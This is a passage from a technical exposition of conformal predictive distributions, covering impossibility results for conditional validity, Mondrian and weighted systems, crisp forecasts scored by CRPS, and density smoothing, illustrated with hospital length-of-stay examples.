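P(the set contains Y | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of the data and almost every x.

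"Almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero, and the probability still averages over the past data. If the object has only a few possible values, the forecaster can meet this condition by building a separate conformal set for each value from the past cases that share it. The condition is hard to meet when no value repeats, as with a severity score recorded to many decimal places.

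### Why no method can be valid for every object

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that when no object repeats, an object-conditionally valid method must produce sets of infinite length. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a hospital has 100 past patients and a method with 90% coverage at every severity, and the new patient has severity exactly 0.37.

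1. Change the population slightly, so that one patient in a million has a severity of exactly 0.37 and always stays 1,000 days.
2. In the changed population, a severity of 0.37 has positive probability, so the method must have 90% coverage there. All these patients stay 1,000 days, so the set for severity 0.37 must contain 1,000 days with probability at least 90%.
3. The 100 past patients include one of the exceptional patients with probability at most 0.0001. The hospital therefore almost always sees data that could equally have come from the original population. So in the original population too, the set for severity 0.37 contains 1,000 days with probability at least 89.99%.
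4. The exceptional patients can be as rare as we like, so this probability is at least 90%.

The same argument works for any severity and any length of stay, so each value, however implausible, is in the set with probability at least 90%. The set therefore has infinite length with probability at least 90%. If its length were below some finite limit more than 10% of the time, it would leave out nearly all of a long enough range that often, so some value in that range would be left out more than 10% of the time.

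A forecaster could do as well without any data, by giving the whole line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. Lei and Wasserman state that the length of the prediction set is infinite with probability 1. This is correct if coverage must hold for each set of past data, as their proof assumes. If coverage may average over the past data, the probability is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, and the forecaster who sometimes gives the empty set shows that this bound can't be raised.

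No such method can give short intervals when stays change smoothly with severity and long ones otherwise, because the proof applies to every population in which no severity repeats, including the smooth ones. A finite data set can't show whether stays spike between the observed severities. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports similar impossibility results for inference about the mean or median label at each object.

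### What this means for a band

The argument also applies to a randomised predictive distribution. Suppose that its value at the true label, Q(Y, τ), had to be uniform at every object. In the changed population, a patient with a severity of 0.37 always stays 1,000 days, so the forecast probability of a stay of at most 1,000 days must be uniform between 0 and 1. As before, the same must be true in the original population and for any number of days y, so the forecast probability of a stay of at most y days averages 1/2 at every y.

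But Q never decreases as y grows, so if it has the same average at 1 day as at 1,000 days, it must have the same value at both. The forecast is then a horizontal line at a random height, which gives every bounded range of stays a probability of zero. A band without a random number does no better, because at every y, even minus 1,000 days, its upper edge must average at least 1/2 and its lower edge at most 1/2.

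The Student t forecast for linear regression avoids this only because it assumes normal noise of constant variance, which excludes the exceptional patients.

Auto-calibration is also a guarantee about particular groups of cases, yet some bands contain an auto-calibrated forecast. This is possible because auto-calibration groups patients by the forecast they receive, so the forecaster can keep the groups large. Binning puts a patient with a severity of 0.37 together with others of similar severity, and the forecast has to be right only for the bin as a whole, which one exceptional patient in a million hardly affects.

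Vovk makes this precise for Venn predictors. The hidden forecast is the true distribution of the new label, conditional on the list of all n+1 cases and their division into categories, but not on which member of its category the new case is. If no severity repeats, the patient's exact severity would reveal which member is the new case, so the hidden forecast cannot condition on it.

### Validity for every large group

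Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) examine a weaker condition in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Coverage must be at least 1 − α in every group that can be defined by patients' features and makes up at least a share δ of the population.

Intervals with coverage 1 − αδ have coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. For example, 99.5% intervals guarantee 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients. They miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fell in one group of 10%, they would be 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that, when no object repeats, essentially no method with this guarantee can have shorter intervals on average. If the labels are normal with constant variance, 99.5% intervals are 43% longer than 95% ones, and the difference grows as δ falls.

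The reason is that the method must also cover groups defined by the label, such as the patients whose stays are in the most extreme tenth for their severity. We can draw a very long list of these patients and another of ordinary patients, then form a population of only the people on the lists, a tenth of them extreme. No two people share a severity, so severity alone identifies the extreme patients, and the method must cover 95% of them. A hospital with 100 past patients from this population would almost never see the same person twice, so its data would be nearly indistinguishable from data from the original population. The method must therefore also cover 95% of the most extreme tenth of stays in the original population.

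The forecaster can get shorter intervals by promising coverage for fewer groups, such as the sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues propose a version of split conformal prediction that gives each patient the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group containing that patient. Whether the intervals are useful depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. Groups defined by distance with d features have VC dimension d + 1. If the VC dimension is far below δn, the intervals are almost as short as the best intervals of this form. If it is 2n + 2 or more, and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, the intervals can be no shorter than if coverage were promised for every group. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the intervals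 efficiently.

### Mondrian predictive systems

The simplest restriction is to fix a few non-overlapping categories, such as mild and severe cases. Mondrian predictive systems rank the new case's score only among the scores in its own category. They use the same formula for Q as conformal predictive systems, but with every count restricted to that category. Vovk proves that this is a randomised predictive system if the categories do not depend on the labels and the score meets the usual conditions. By the rank argument, the value of Q at the true label is uniformly distributed within each category.

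The data have to be exchangeable only within each category, as *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) points out. If a hospital starts to admit a larger share of severe cases, the forecasts stay valid as long as the new severe cases are like the earlier severe ones. The forecaster can also use a different score in each category.

Dividing the cases into categories helps in the earlier example, where the label is uniform between −x and x. The kernel method gave about an 85% probability to a label within ±0.5 for every object x between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that a Mondrian system divides the 1,000 cases into ten equal categories by x and uses the label as its score. For objects below 0.1, it puts all but about 1% of the probability within ±0.1. For objects above 0.9, it gives about a 53% probability to a label within ±0.5, and the true probability at x = 1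 is 50%. The drawback is that the thickness increases from 1/1,001 to about 1/101.

When the score is the label itself, the band is the conformal binning band and contains an auto-calibrated forecast. With any other score, the guarantee is only the weaker one of probabilistic calibration within each category. Suppose that half the patients in the severe category have predicted stays below 10 days, and their actual stays are spread evenly within one day of the prediction. The other half have longer predicted stays, and their actual stays are spread evenly within nine days of the prediction.

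A system that scores each patient by the label minus the prediction pools these errors, so it gives every patient about a 44% chance of a stay that differs from the prediction by more than a day. The true chance is zero for the predictable half, which includes everyone whose forecast is centred on 8 days, and 89% for the other half. The 44% is therefore about right on average over the category.

According to Vovk, Mondrian systems also lack one advantage of conformal ones, the independence of successive values in online prediction.

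### Learning the true distribution

Besides being valid, a forecast should come closer to the true distribution of the label given the object as data accumulate. Vovk calls a predictive system consistent for a distribution of the data if, for every bounded continuous function f,

(average of f under the forecast) − E(f(Y) | X = x) → 0 in probability as n grows,

where x is the new object. For example, f(y) could be the cost of a stay of y days, up to some maximum. The expected cost under the forecast then approaches the true expected cost for such a patient. A system is universally consistent if it is consistent for every distribution of IID data.

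The Least Squares Prediction Machine is not universally consistent, because a straight line cannot fit a curved relationship no matter how many cases there are. Vovk cites a result that, under natural conditions, universally consistent forecasts lead to optimal decisions in the long run if we choose the action with the highest expected utility under those forecasts.

Vovk uses a histogram to prove that universally consistent Mondrian systems exist. Suppose the only feature is a severity between 0 and 1. The forecaster divides this range into equal cells and issues the Dempster–Hill forecast from the past labels in the new patient's cell. As n grows, the cells become narrower, but slowly enough that the number of patients in each keeps growing. If severities are evenly spread, 4,096 past patients could fill 64 cells with about 64 patients each, and about a million could fill 1,024 cells with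 about 1,024 each.

The forecast has two sources of error, and both vanish:

- **The cell contains patients with other severities.** Vovk makes the cell widths powers of 2, so that each cell lies inside an earlier one. A theorem of Paul Lévy then implies that the average of f(Y) over the cell converges to its average at the patient's own severity. This requires no smoothness, although it may take very long.
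- **The cell contains a limited number of patients.** This number tends to infinity, so by the law of large numbers the average of f over the past labels in the cell approaches the true average for the cell.

When an object, such as a patient, has several features, Vovk first converts them into a single number. The conversion loses no information, but it can give very different patients similar numbers, so the construction proves that such systems exist but is not a practical method.

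A conformal system can also be universally consistent. It ranks all the cases together, so Vovk scores each case by the share of the other cases in its cell that have a lower label, breaking ties at random. A postulated stay longer than 70% of the past stays in its cell scores 0.7. In every cell with many cases, about 70% of the cases score below 0.7, so the forecast probability of a stay no longer than the postulated one is about 0.7, as in the Mondrian system.

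A forecaster that gives up exact validity doesn't need the random number or the band. Vovk's deterministic forecaster outputs the empirical distribution of the past labels in the cell, which gives each of the N labels probability 1/N. This forecast is a single, ordinary distribution function, and the forecaster is universally consistent by the same proof. Between past labels, the forecast lies inside the Mondrian band, whose thickness is 1/(N+1).

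Exact validity with a finite number of cases therefore requires imprecise forecasts, but learning the distribution does not. The deterministic forecaster's calibration error within each cell also shrinks to zero, but it is never guaranteed to be exactly zero.

Universal consistency is compatible with the impossibility of object-conditional validity because the impossibility result covers all distributions at once for a given number of cases, whereas consistency fixes the distribution and lets n grow. In the population with one exceptional patient in a million, the histogram forecaster's predictions for patients with a severity of 0.37 eventually concentrate near 1,000 days. But with the cell widths above, the exceptional patients make up half of their cell only after about a trillion past patients.

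Consistency therefore promises nothing about any particular sample size, and Vovk lists the best possible speed of learning as an open question. Lei and Wasserman answer a related question for prediction sets, assuming that the density of the label changes smoothly with the object. They measure the error by the length of the mismatch between the set and the ideal one at the worst object. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee that this error shrinks faster than

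n^(−1/(d + 2 + 1/β)),

where d is the number of features and β measures how smooth the density is in the label. Their own method, which uses cells in a similar way, achieves this rate. With β = 1 and one feature, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With ten features, it takes about 8,000 times as much, and they say that their bands are unsuitable when there are many features.

### When the population changes

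Every guarantee so far requires exchangeable data, at least within each category. Jef Jonkers and colleagues developed weighted conformal predictive systems for covariate shift, in which the distribution of objects changes but the distribution of the label given the object does not. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* extends the idea to other kinds of shift.

The extension replaces the equal chances in the rank argument with weights. If half of a hospital's past patients were severe cases but 80% of its new ones are, severe cases are 1.6 times as common as before and mild ones 0.4 times as common. Among the n+1 cases, a severe one is therefore four times as likely as a mild one to be the new patient. The forecaster weights each case in proportion to its ratio, 1.6 or 0.4, and uses the weighted empirical distribution of the labels.

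For the Dempster–Hill band, the thickness becomes

w(new) / (sum of all n+1 weights).

If the hospital has 50 mild and 49 severe past patients, the past weights sum to 98.4, and the band is 0.016 thick for a new severe patient and 0.004 thick for a mild one, compared with 0.01 without the shift. If only 5% of the old population had been severe, the weight of a severe case would be 16. With 94 mild and 5 severe past patients, the band for a new severe patient would then be 0.14 thick, because few past cases resemble those the hospital now sees. A Mondrian band for severe patients alone would be about as thick, at 0.17, and could be computed without knowing the new mix.

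The theorem holds for any joint distribution of the data, provided that the forecaster knows the weights. Under covariate shift, the weights depend on how much more or less common each kind of object has become, which the forecaster can often estimate from the objects alone. Estimating the weights is much harder if the labels of similar objects change, as when hospitals discharge similar patients earlier every year. The weights then depend on how the distribution of stays is changing, which is largely what the forecaster is trying to learn.

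Estimating the weights makes the band thicker. The forecaster chooses a range for each weight so that all the true weights lie within their ranges with, say, 95% probability, then takes the lowest and highest forecasts over all weights in these ranges. The resulting band contains a calibrated forecast with probability at least 95%.

Uncertainty about the weights can widen the band considerably. Suppose that 99 past patients and the new one all have equal estimated weights, and that 50 of the past patients had a length of stay of at most y. If the estimates are exact, the Dempster–Hill band at y runs from 0.50 to 0.51. If each true weight could be up to 10% higher or lower than its estimate, the band runs from 0.45 to 0.56. If each could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, it runs from 0.20 to 0.81. More patients narrow this band only if they also make the weights more certain.

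In the paper's experiments, the bands were calibrated, and they became thicker under stronger shifts and thinner with more data. The experiments included biomolecule design, where earlier results influence which molecules to test next.

### How much coverage varies

Since exact coverage at every object is impossible, recent work has tried to bound how far coverage can differ from its average. One source of variation is the training set. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) considers guarantees that hold for most draws of the training set instead of on average over them. Such guarantees matter to a hospital that calibrates a method once and then uses it for years.

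For split conformal prediction, Vovk in 2012 and John Duchi in 2025 gave the bound

P(coverage with this calibration set ≥ 1 − α − γ) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nγ²),

where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, for example, the coverage of a 90% interval is at least 85% for more than 99% of calibration sets. The exact variation is easy to calculate if scores have a continuous distribution. The coverage is then the true distribution function of the scores evaluated at the threshold, which behaves like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. For 90% intervals, its standard deviation is about 0.03 with 100 calibration cases and just under 0.01 with 1,000.

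Coverage can vary much more between objects. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that, for any share δ,

P(coverage at the new object ≥ 1 − α/δ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the miss rate averages at most α across patients, it can exceed α/δ for at most a fraction δ of them. With 95% intervals, at least three quarters of patients have coverage of at least 80%, and at least 90% have coverage of at least 50%. The bound holds for any valid prediction interval, including one from a predictive band. It is consistent with the impossibility result because it still allows 5% of patients to have zero coverage.

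A tighter bound uses the variance V of coverage across objects. For at least a share 1 − δ of objects, coverage is at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

With V = 0.01 and 95% intervals, at least 90% of patients have coverage of at least 65%, compared with 50% under the simple bound. Colombo also gives a version that replaces V with its largest possible value, α(1 − α), but this is never better than the simple bound.

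Colombo estimated V for four conformal methods on four data sets and obtained values between 0.007 and 0.015 for 95% prediction sets. For each test case, the estimate uses the share of about log n neighbours that the method covered, which means five neighbours when there are a few hundred cases. Even if coverage were exactly 95% for every case, chance alone would give a share based on five cases a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5, or about 0.0095.

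On the two regression data sets, which are smaller, much of the measured variance may therefore be noise. Overestimating V makes the bound too cautious, which is harmless, but it makes the estimates a poor way to compare methods. On the data set about crime in US communities, for instance, the four estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.010, and each varied by about 0.003 between random splits of the data.

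## Choosing one distribution from the band, and how the choices perform

A program that allocates beds needs a single distribution function, as do most people who use forecasts. Allen and colleagues call the function chosen from the band a *crisp* distribution. The calibrated forecast inside the band depends on the label to be forecast, so the forecaster cannot issue it, and any function issued instead is in general only approximately calibrated. The forecaster also has to place the probability beyond the smallest and largest labels by convention, because the data do not determine where it lies.

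### The candidates

For the four past stays of 2, 3, 5 and 9 days, the main candidates are as follows.

| Length of stay y (days) | Band | Random τ, here 0.3 | Midpoint | Empirical distribution | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| between 2 and 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| between 3 and 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
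| between 5 and 9 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| above 9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 |

Only the random choice keeps exact calibration, but its squared error is larger on average than the midpoint's. Where the band has thickness t, the average difference is t²/12, whether or not the stay turns out to be longer than y. That is 0.003 here and less than 0.00001 with a hundred cases, so for larger data sets the better reason to avoid τ is that two hospitals with the same records would issue different forecasts.

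The midpoint starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.9, so it is not yet a distribution function. Allen and colleagues choose a number C well beyond all the past labels, and set the function to 0 below −C and to 1 above C. This places a tenth of the probability at −C and another tenth at C, though both points are arbitrary.

The empirical distribution needs no such number. Allen and colleagues recommend it for conformal binning, where the forecast is the distribution of the past labels in the new patient's bin. It lies inside the band, and the forecaster can compute it without trying any labels, if the bins do not depend on the labels. In their tests, it gave similar results to the midpoint. Its weakness is that it gives no probability to labels beyond the past ones.

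The usual crisp version of a split conformal forecast is also an empirical distribution, that of the jump points rather than the labels. Tudor and colleagues prove that, with N calibration cases, the probability that this function's value at the true label is at most u differs from u by at most 1/N + 1/(N+1). The rank argument gives a bound about half as large. The value is equally likely to be any of 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, so the difference never exceeds 1/(N+1), which is 0.01 with 99 cases.

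### The continuous ranked probability score

The minimax rule and most comparisons between forecasts rely on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Vovk and colleagues used to compare split and cross-conformal forecasts. For a forecast F and an actual label y, it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − [1 if z ≥ y, otherwise 0])² dz.

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives equal probability to stays of 2 and 8 days, and the patient stays 4. Between 2 and 4 days, F is 0.5 and should be 0, which adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the score. Between 4 and 8 days, F is 0.5 and should be 1, which adds 4 × 0.25 = 1. The score is 1.5 days. A forecast that gave all its probability to 8 days would have scored 4, because the score of a single-value forecast is its absolute error.

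The CRPS rewards both calibration and sharpness, and it is infinite for a function that never reaches 1. The function with τ = 0.3 remains at 0.86 however long the stay, so its squared error of 0.02 adds up without limit. Vovk and colleagues have a different reason for making conformal forecasts crisp before scoring them. The CRPS needs a single function, and the forecast is a band. They add that in practice the band is usually thin enough to ignore, even for fairly small data sets.

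### The minimax rule

For conformal IDR, the band based on isotonic distributional regression, Allen and colleagues propose issuing the forecast that minimizes the worst-case loss, meaning the most by which it could score worse than the hidden calibrated forecast. Vovk, Petej and Valentina Fedorova used the same idea in 2015 to merge the two probabilities of a Venn–Abers predictor.

This idea fails when applied directly to the CRPS. If the new label is very large, the hidden forecast follows the lower edge of the band, which stays below 1. The issued forecast may be above that edge at every threshold between the past labels and the new one, and the loss then grows without limit as the label grows. Allen and colleagues therefore apply the idea separately at each threshold y. Let L and U be the band's lower and upper values at y, and F the value to be chosen.

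1. If the label is above y, the issued forecast has a squared error of F². The hidden forecast is at least L, so its squared error is at least L². The loss is at most F² − L².
2. If the label is at most y, the issued forecast has a squared error of (1 − F)². The hidden forecast is at most U, so its squared error is at least (1 − U)². The loss is at most (1 − F)² − (1 − U)².
3. Raising F increases the loss in step 1 and reduces the loss in step 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal: F² − L² = (1 − F)² − (1 − U)².

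The F² terms cancel, which leaves

F = U − U²/2 + L²/2.

With L = 0.4 and U = 0.6, F = 0.6 − 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.5, the midpoint. With L = 0 and U = 0.2, F = 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, which is much closer to U. The worst loss is then 0.032 for either outcome. At the midpoint of 0.1, it would be 0.01 if the label is above y and 0.17 otherwise.

The formula moves the midpoint towards 1/2 by a fraction U − L of the distance between them. For L = 0 and U = 0.2, the midpoint is 0.1, which is 0.4 away from 1/2. The formula shortens this distance by a fifth, to 0.32, so the forecast is 0.18. If the gap U − L is small, the forecast is close to the midpoint. If the band runs from 0 to 1, the forecast is 0.5.

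The result never decreases in y, because U − U²/2 increases with U and L²/2 increases with L. But it still needs an arbitrary endpoint C, and the choice of C can matter a lot. For the patient with the longest predicted stay, the conformal IDR band runs from 0 to 1 at every y above the past labels. The rule gives 0.5 there, so it puts half of this patient's probability at C.

The rule is also rather cautious, because it guards equally against both outcomes even where one is unlikely. For the four stays, the next stay is below 2 days with probability only 1/5, on average over possible data sets, but the rule's protection against that case makes it perform worse in the others. A user who cares about average performance may do just as well with the midpoint or the empirical distribution.

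The result also depends on the score, though usually only slightly. With the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the rule for two outcomes becomes U/(1 + U − L). For the Venn predictor that gave probabilities of 0.35 and 0.40 for a long stay, both rules give 0.381.

### Tests of crisp forecasts

Allen and colleagues compared crisp versions of the Least Squares Prediction Machine (LSPM), conformal IDR and conformal binning in two simulations and two applications, using a single feature in each.

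In the first simulation, Allen and colleagues drew a feature x uniformly between 0 and 10 and a label from a gamma distribution whose mean and spread both grow with x. At x = 1 the label has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and at x = 9 it has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of about 10. They trained the methods on 2,000 cases, using ten bins for conformal binning, and scored them on 5,000 new cases. All three methods were probabilistically calibrated, but conformal IDR and conformal binning had an average CRPS about 8% lower than the LSPM's. A forecaster who knew the true distribution would have had an average CRPS of 3.45.

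The LSPM adds much the same set of past errors to every prediction, so its forecasts are too wide where x is small and too narrow where x is large. These faults in width cancel in a check of overall coverage, but Allen and colleagues found them by checking threshold calibration. The LSPM's forecasts were underconfident at low thresholds and overconfident at high ones, while those of the other two methods were close to correct at every threshold. The CRPS adds up errors across thresholds, so these faults also worsen the LSPM's score.

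The second simulation tested conformal IDR when its ordering assumption fails. The label was normal with mean 2x + 5 sin(x) and standard deviation x/5, so the average label decreases from about x = 2 to x = 4.3 instead of rising. Conformal IDR was marginally worse than binning but still better than the LSPM, which also did worse than before because a straight line fits this curve badly. All three methods remained probabilistically calibrated.

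In the first application, Allen and colleagues forecast the daily mean temperature 24 hours ahead at 35 weather stations in central Europe. The feature was the average of an ensemble, a set of runs of a numerical weather model. They fitted the methods separately for each station, using forecasts from earlier years at a similar time of year, and tested them on daily forecasts from 2017 and 2018. The three methods scored similarly, with binning slightly worse. All of them appeared calibrated, whereas the raw ensemble was much too narrow and scored 0.924. The LSPM was also threshold calibrated here, which suggests that the size of the forecast error hardly depends on the temperature forecast.

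The second application was the test mentioned at the start, on 77,312 stays in 18 Swiss intensive care units. For each unit, Allen and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the logarithm of the length of stay on variables such as age, sex, illness severity and nursing workload. The three methods used the predicted stay as their feature. Conformal IDR scored 10% better than the LSPM, and binning also beat the LSPM. The LSPM had significant biases at individual thresholds, which again cancelled out in its overall coverage.

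The LSPM is at a disadvantage because the spread of stays depends on the predicted stay. It also fails to reproduce the jumps in the distribution at the hours when units usually discharge patients. It adds each past patient's error to a new prediction, which scatters the discharge times over the whole day. Binning and conformal IDR keep the jumps because they put their probability on observed stays.

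The LSPM falls behind when the shape or spread of the labels depends on the features, or when the relationship is curved. It does as well as the other methods when the features shift only the location of the labels, and do so linearly. But the LSPM is only one conformal system, and perhaps a weak one for these tests. A conformal system that rescales the errors for each patient, or scores each label by its position in an estimated distribution, would probably reduce the difference.

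Conformal IDR has its own weakness because it relies on a single ordering of the patients. Vovk and colleagues demonstrate this weakness in an older, related method. In a version of their example about patients' stays, half of all patients always stay two days, and the other half stay one day or three days with equal probability. With plenty of data, the average scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Probability of 1, 2, 3 days for steady patients | Probability of 1, 2, 3 days for variable patients | Average CRPS (days) |
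|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, or one bin for each kind | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Isotonic, with variable patients ranked lower | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| LSPM | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.375 |

Both kinds of patient stay two days on average, so neither ranks above the other. The isotonic fit can separate them only on one side of the average, and ranking the variable patients higher gives the same score. The LSPM cannot separate them at all. Binning separates them fully, provided the forecaster thinks to divide the patients this way.

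### Thickness as uncertainty about the forecast

A crisp distribution doesn't show how wide the band was, so Allen and colleagues suggest reporting the thickness of the conformal IDR band next to the forecast. The spread of the crisp forecast expresses aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the label that would remain even if the forecaster knew its distribution. They argue that the thickness expresses epistemic uncertainty, the forecaster's uncertainty about that distribution. They propose a traffic light for this uncertainty: low if the thickness is below 0.25, medium if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and high if it is above 0.5.

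Their results partly fit this reading. The temperature bands were mostly thin, and the thick ones tended to occur in the winter and summer of 2018, when the model predicted unusually low or high temperatures. The intensive care bands generally had a thickness close to zero, and units with more data had thinner bands on average. Only 54 of the 77,312 bands had a thickness of 1. The choice of crisp function therefore made little difference for nearly all these patients.

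It is much harder to show that the thickness is the right size. In the temperature data, thickness had little association with the CRPS of the crisp forecast. Allen and colleagues say this illustrates that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct, since a forecast can be sharp while its band is thick. But a measure unrelated to forecast quality would also have little association with the CRPS.

They acknowledge that no established method exists for checking statements of epistemic uncertainty, and cite negative results by Viktor Bengs and colleagues on scoring rules for them. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the probability of a long stay is 50%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Both expect a long stay half of the time, so a single patient's outcome can't favour one over the other. In a simulation, where the true distribution is known, one could at least test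 whether forecasts with thicker bands are further from the truth.

The thickness is also likely to understate the forecast's error. Allen and colleagues explain that the band has a width only because the new label is missing from the data. The thickness therefore measures how much one more label could change the forecast, and leaves out the sampling error in all the others. A bin with four past stays has a thickness of 0.2, which gets a green light, but its typical error at the median is 0.25. The thickness can overstate the error too, because the conformal IDR band can have a thickness of 1 even when it locates the label almost exactly. Thickness seems useful as a warning that a patient is unlike most past patients, but not as an estimate of how wrong the forecast is.

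### Expected values and extreme labels

The convention for the extremes matters most when the user wants an expected value. With 0 as the lower endpoint, the band for the four past stays allows any expected stay from 3.8 days upwards. If no stay can exceed C = 20 days, the range is 3.8 to 7.8, and if C = 100, it is 3.8 to 23.8. Each crisp choice gives a single mean, but that mean still depends on what is assumed about the longest possible stay. With C = 20, the midpoint function has a mean of 5.8 days and the minimax function a mean of 6.6. With C = 100, the means are 13.8 and 21.0. The empirical distribution has a mean of 4.75 days whatever the limit, but only because it gives no probability to stays longer than nine days.

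If labels can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the band gives no finite bounds at all. As mentioned earlier, Petej and Vovk deal with this by clipping extreme labels. Their method estimates the expected label directly, without a predictive distribution. The forecaster fits a regression model on separate data, chooses a small number m, and clips the new label to the range from the m-th smallest to the m-th largest of k calibration labels. By the rank argument, the new label falls below this range with probability at most m/(k+1), and the same holds above it. So clipping leaves the label unchanged with probability at least

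1 − 2m/(k+1).

With 999 calibration cases and m = 1, this is the 99.8% given earlier.

The method treats the k calibration labels and the new label alike, clipping the m largest and m smallest of the k + 1. To find the upper end of the interval, the forecaster assumes that the new label is among the m largest, which leaves m − 1 calibration labels to clip at the top and m at the bottom. The forecaster then fits an increasing regression of the labels on the model's predictions and takes the fitted value for the new case. To find the lower end, the forecaster does the same but assumes that the new label is among the m smallest.

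The eight calibration patients used earlier to illustrate conformal IDR stayed 2, 1, 6, 3, 4, 9, 5 and 12 days, in order of predicted stay, and the new patient falls in the middle. For m = 1, the upper fit raises the shortest stay from 1 day to 2 and gives the new patient 12 days. The labels in order are then 2, 2, 6, 3, **12**, 4, 9, 5, 12, and the fit pools the new patient with the next three, for an average of 7.5 days. The lower fit reduces the longest stay from 12 days to 9 and gives the new patient 1 day. The labels are then 2, 1, 6, 3, **1**, 4, 9, 5, 9, and the fit pools the new patient with the previous two, for an average of 3.3 days. The interval therefore runs from 3.3 to 7.5 days, whereas both ends would be infinite without clipping.

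The interval is guaranteed to contain a perfectly calibrated estimate of the clipped label, not the original one. For quantities such as insurance losses, the rare labels that clipping changes may account for much of the expected value. A larger m gives narrower intervals but changes more labels. In simulated data with occasional outliers, the average interval width was 0.39 standard deviations of the labels for m = 1 and 0.13 for m = 10.

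To obtain a single estimate, Petej and Vovk use the minimax idea again, with the squared error. For the eight patients this gives 5.8 days, slightly closer to the middle of the range of stays than the midpoint, 5.4 days. They then average such estimates over ten folds of the data, so that every case is used for both fitting and calibration. The resulting point predictions have no formal guarantee, but Petej and Vovk test whether they are more accurate than the original model's.

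They applied this recalibration to seven standard regression methods on eleven synthetic data sets of 10,000 cases, and repeated each experiment 100 times. With m = 1, recalibration reduced the typical error, averaged over the seven methods, on all eleven data sets. The reduction was between 0.5% and 3.3% on nine of them, 7% on one whose labels were almost bounded, and 30% on an irregular one.

These averages overstate how much recalibration usually helps, because most of the gain came from the Lasso and the Elastic Net, two forms of linear regression that shrink the coefficients towards zero. Shrinkage makes predictions too similar to one another, and recalibration can spread them out again. On data with a linear relationship and normal noise, recalibration reduced the Elastic Net's error from 3.51 to 3.15 but raised that of ordinary least squares from 3.00 to 3.02. On the irregular data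 set, it raised the random forest's error from 6.6 to 47.3, probably because the forest's predictions were already nearly exact and recalibration replaced them with coarser averages. Results with 1,000 cases were mixed or worse, and on four real data sets there was only a weak tendency to improve. Petej and Vovk call the improvement limited.

### Making decisions

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues describe automatic decision making as a new use of conformal prediction, and Vovk and Claus Bendtsen studied it in 2018. Given a predictive distribution, the natural procedure is to compute the expected loss of each possible action and choose the action with the lowest.

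Some of the guarantee still holds for decisions that depend on one quantile. For the ward that reserves beds, where a day of shortage costs as much as three idle days, the best choice is the 0.75 quantile. If the ward takes this quantile from a conformal forecast with 99 calibration cases, the probability that a patient outstays the reservation, averaged over patients, is within about one percentage point of 25%. The convention for the extremes does not affect this quantile.

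The cost has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, mild cases stay up to 5 days and severe ones stay between 5 and 25. A forecaster who gives everyone the overall distribution reserves 15 days for every patient, while one who uses the patient's group reserves 3.75 days for mild cases and 20 for severe ones. Exactly 25% of patients outstay their reservation under both forecasters, but using the group lowers the average cost per patient from 11.25 to 4.7, in units of one idle day.

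Extreme labels also affect expected costs. If the cost grows with the length of stay up to a maximum M, the band's lower and upper expected costs differ by at most M times the band's thickness. With a maximum cost of 10,000 francs and a thickness of 0.01, they differ by at most 100 francs. If the cost has no maximum, the upper expected cost may be infinite, and the decision then depends on the convention for C.

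### Densities and samples

Some uses need a density, which shows how probability is concentrated around each value. Tudor and colleagues give the example of valuing a house whose energy label is uncertain. If we have a density for the price under each possible label, we can use Bayes's rule to turn an observed price into probabilities for the labels. But a crisp conformal distribution rises only in jumps, so it has no density.

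The obvious remedy is to spread each jump evenly over the gap to the next one, but the result is extremely noisy. With 99 calibration cases, two jump points 0.01 days apart produce a density of 1 per day between them, even if the neighbouring gaps have a density of 0.1. Tudor and colleagues propose two remedies that keep approximate calibration:

- **Quantile matching** keeps only K quantiles of the conformal distribution, such as the 1%, 2%, …, 99% points, and spreads the probability between them. For the step function through these quantiles, the calibration error is at most 1/K + 1/(N+1) with N calibration cases. For K = 100 and N = 1,000, that is 0.011.
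- **Kernel smoothing** replaces each jump by a smooth rise. The forecaster chooses a tolerance ε, and the method finds the widest rise that keeps the curve within ε of the middle of every jump. The calibration error is then at most ε plus half the largest jump plus 1/(N+1).

The methods were tested on about 1.1 million simulated house sales with a known price distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases, the average squared error of the density was 0.47 for the noisy remedy and 0.18 for quantile matching. With 275,043 calibration cases, both errors were about 0.17. The CRPS was between 0.107 and 0.109 for every method and sample size. It depends on the distribution function, which smoothing hardly changes, so a good CRPS is not evidence of a good density.

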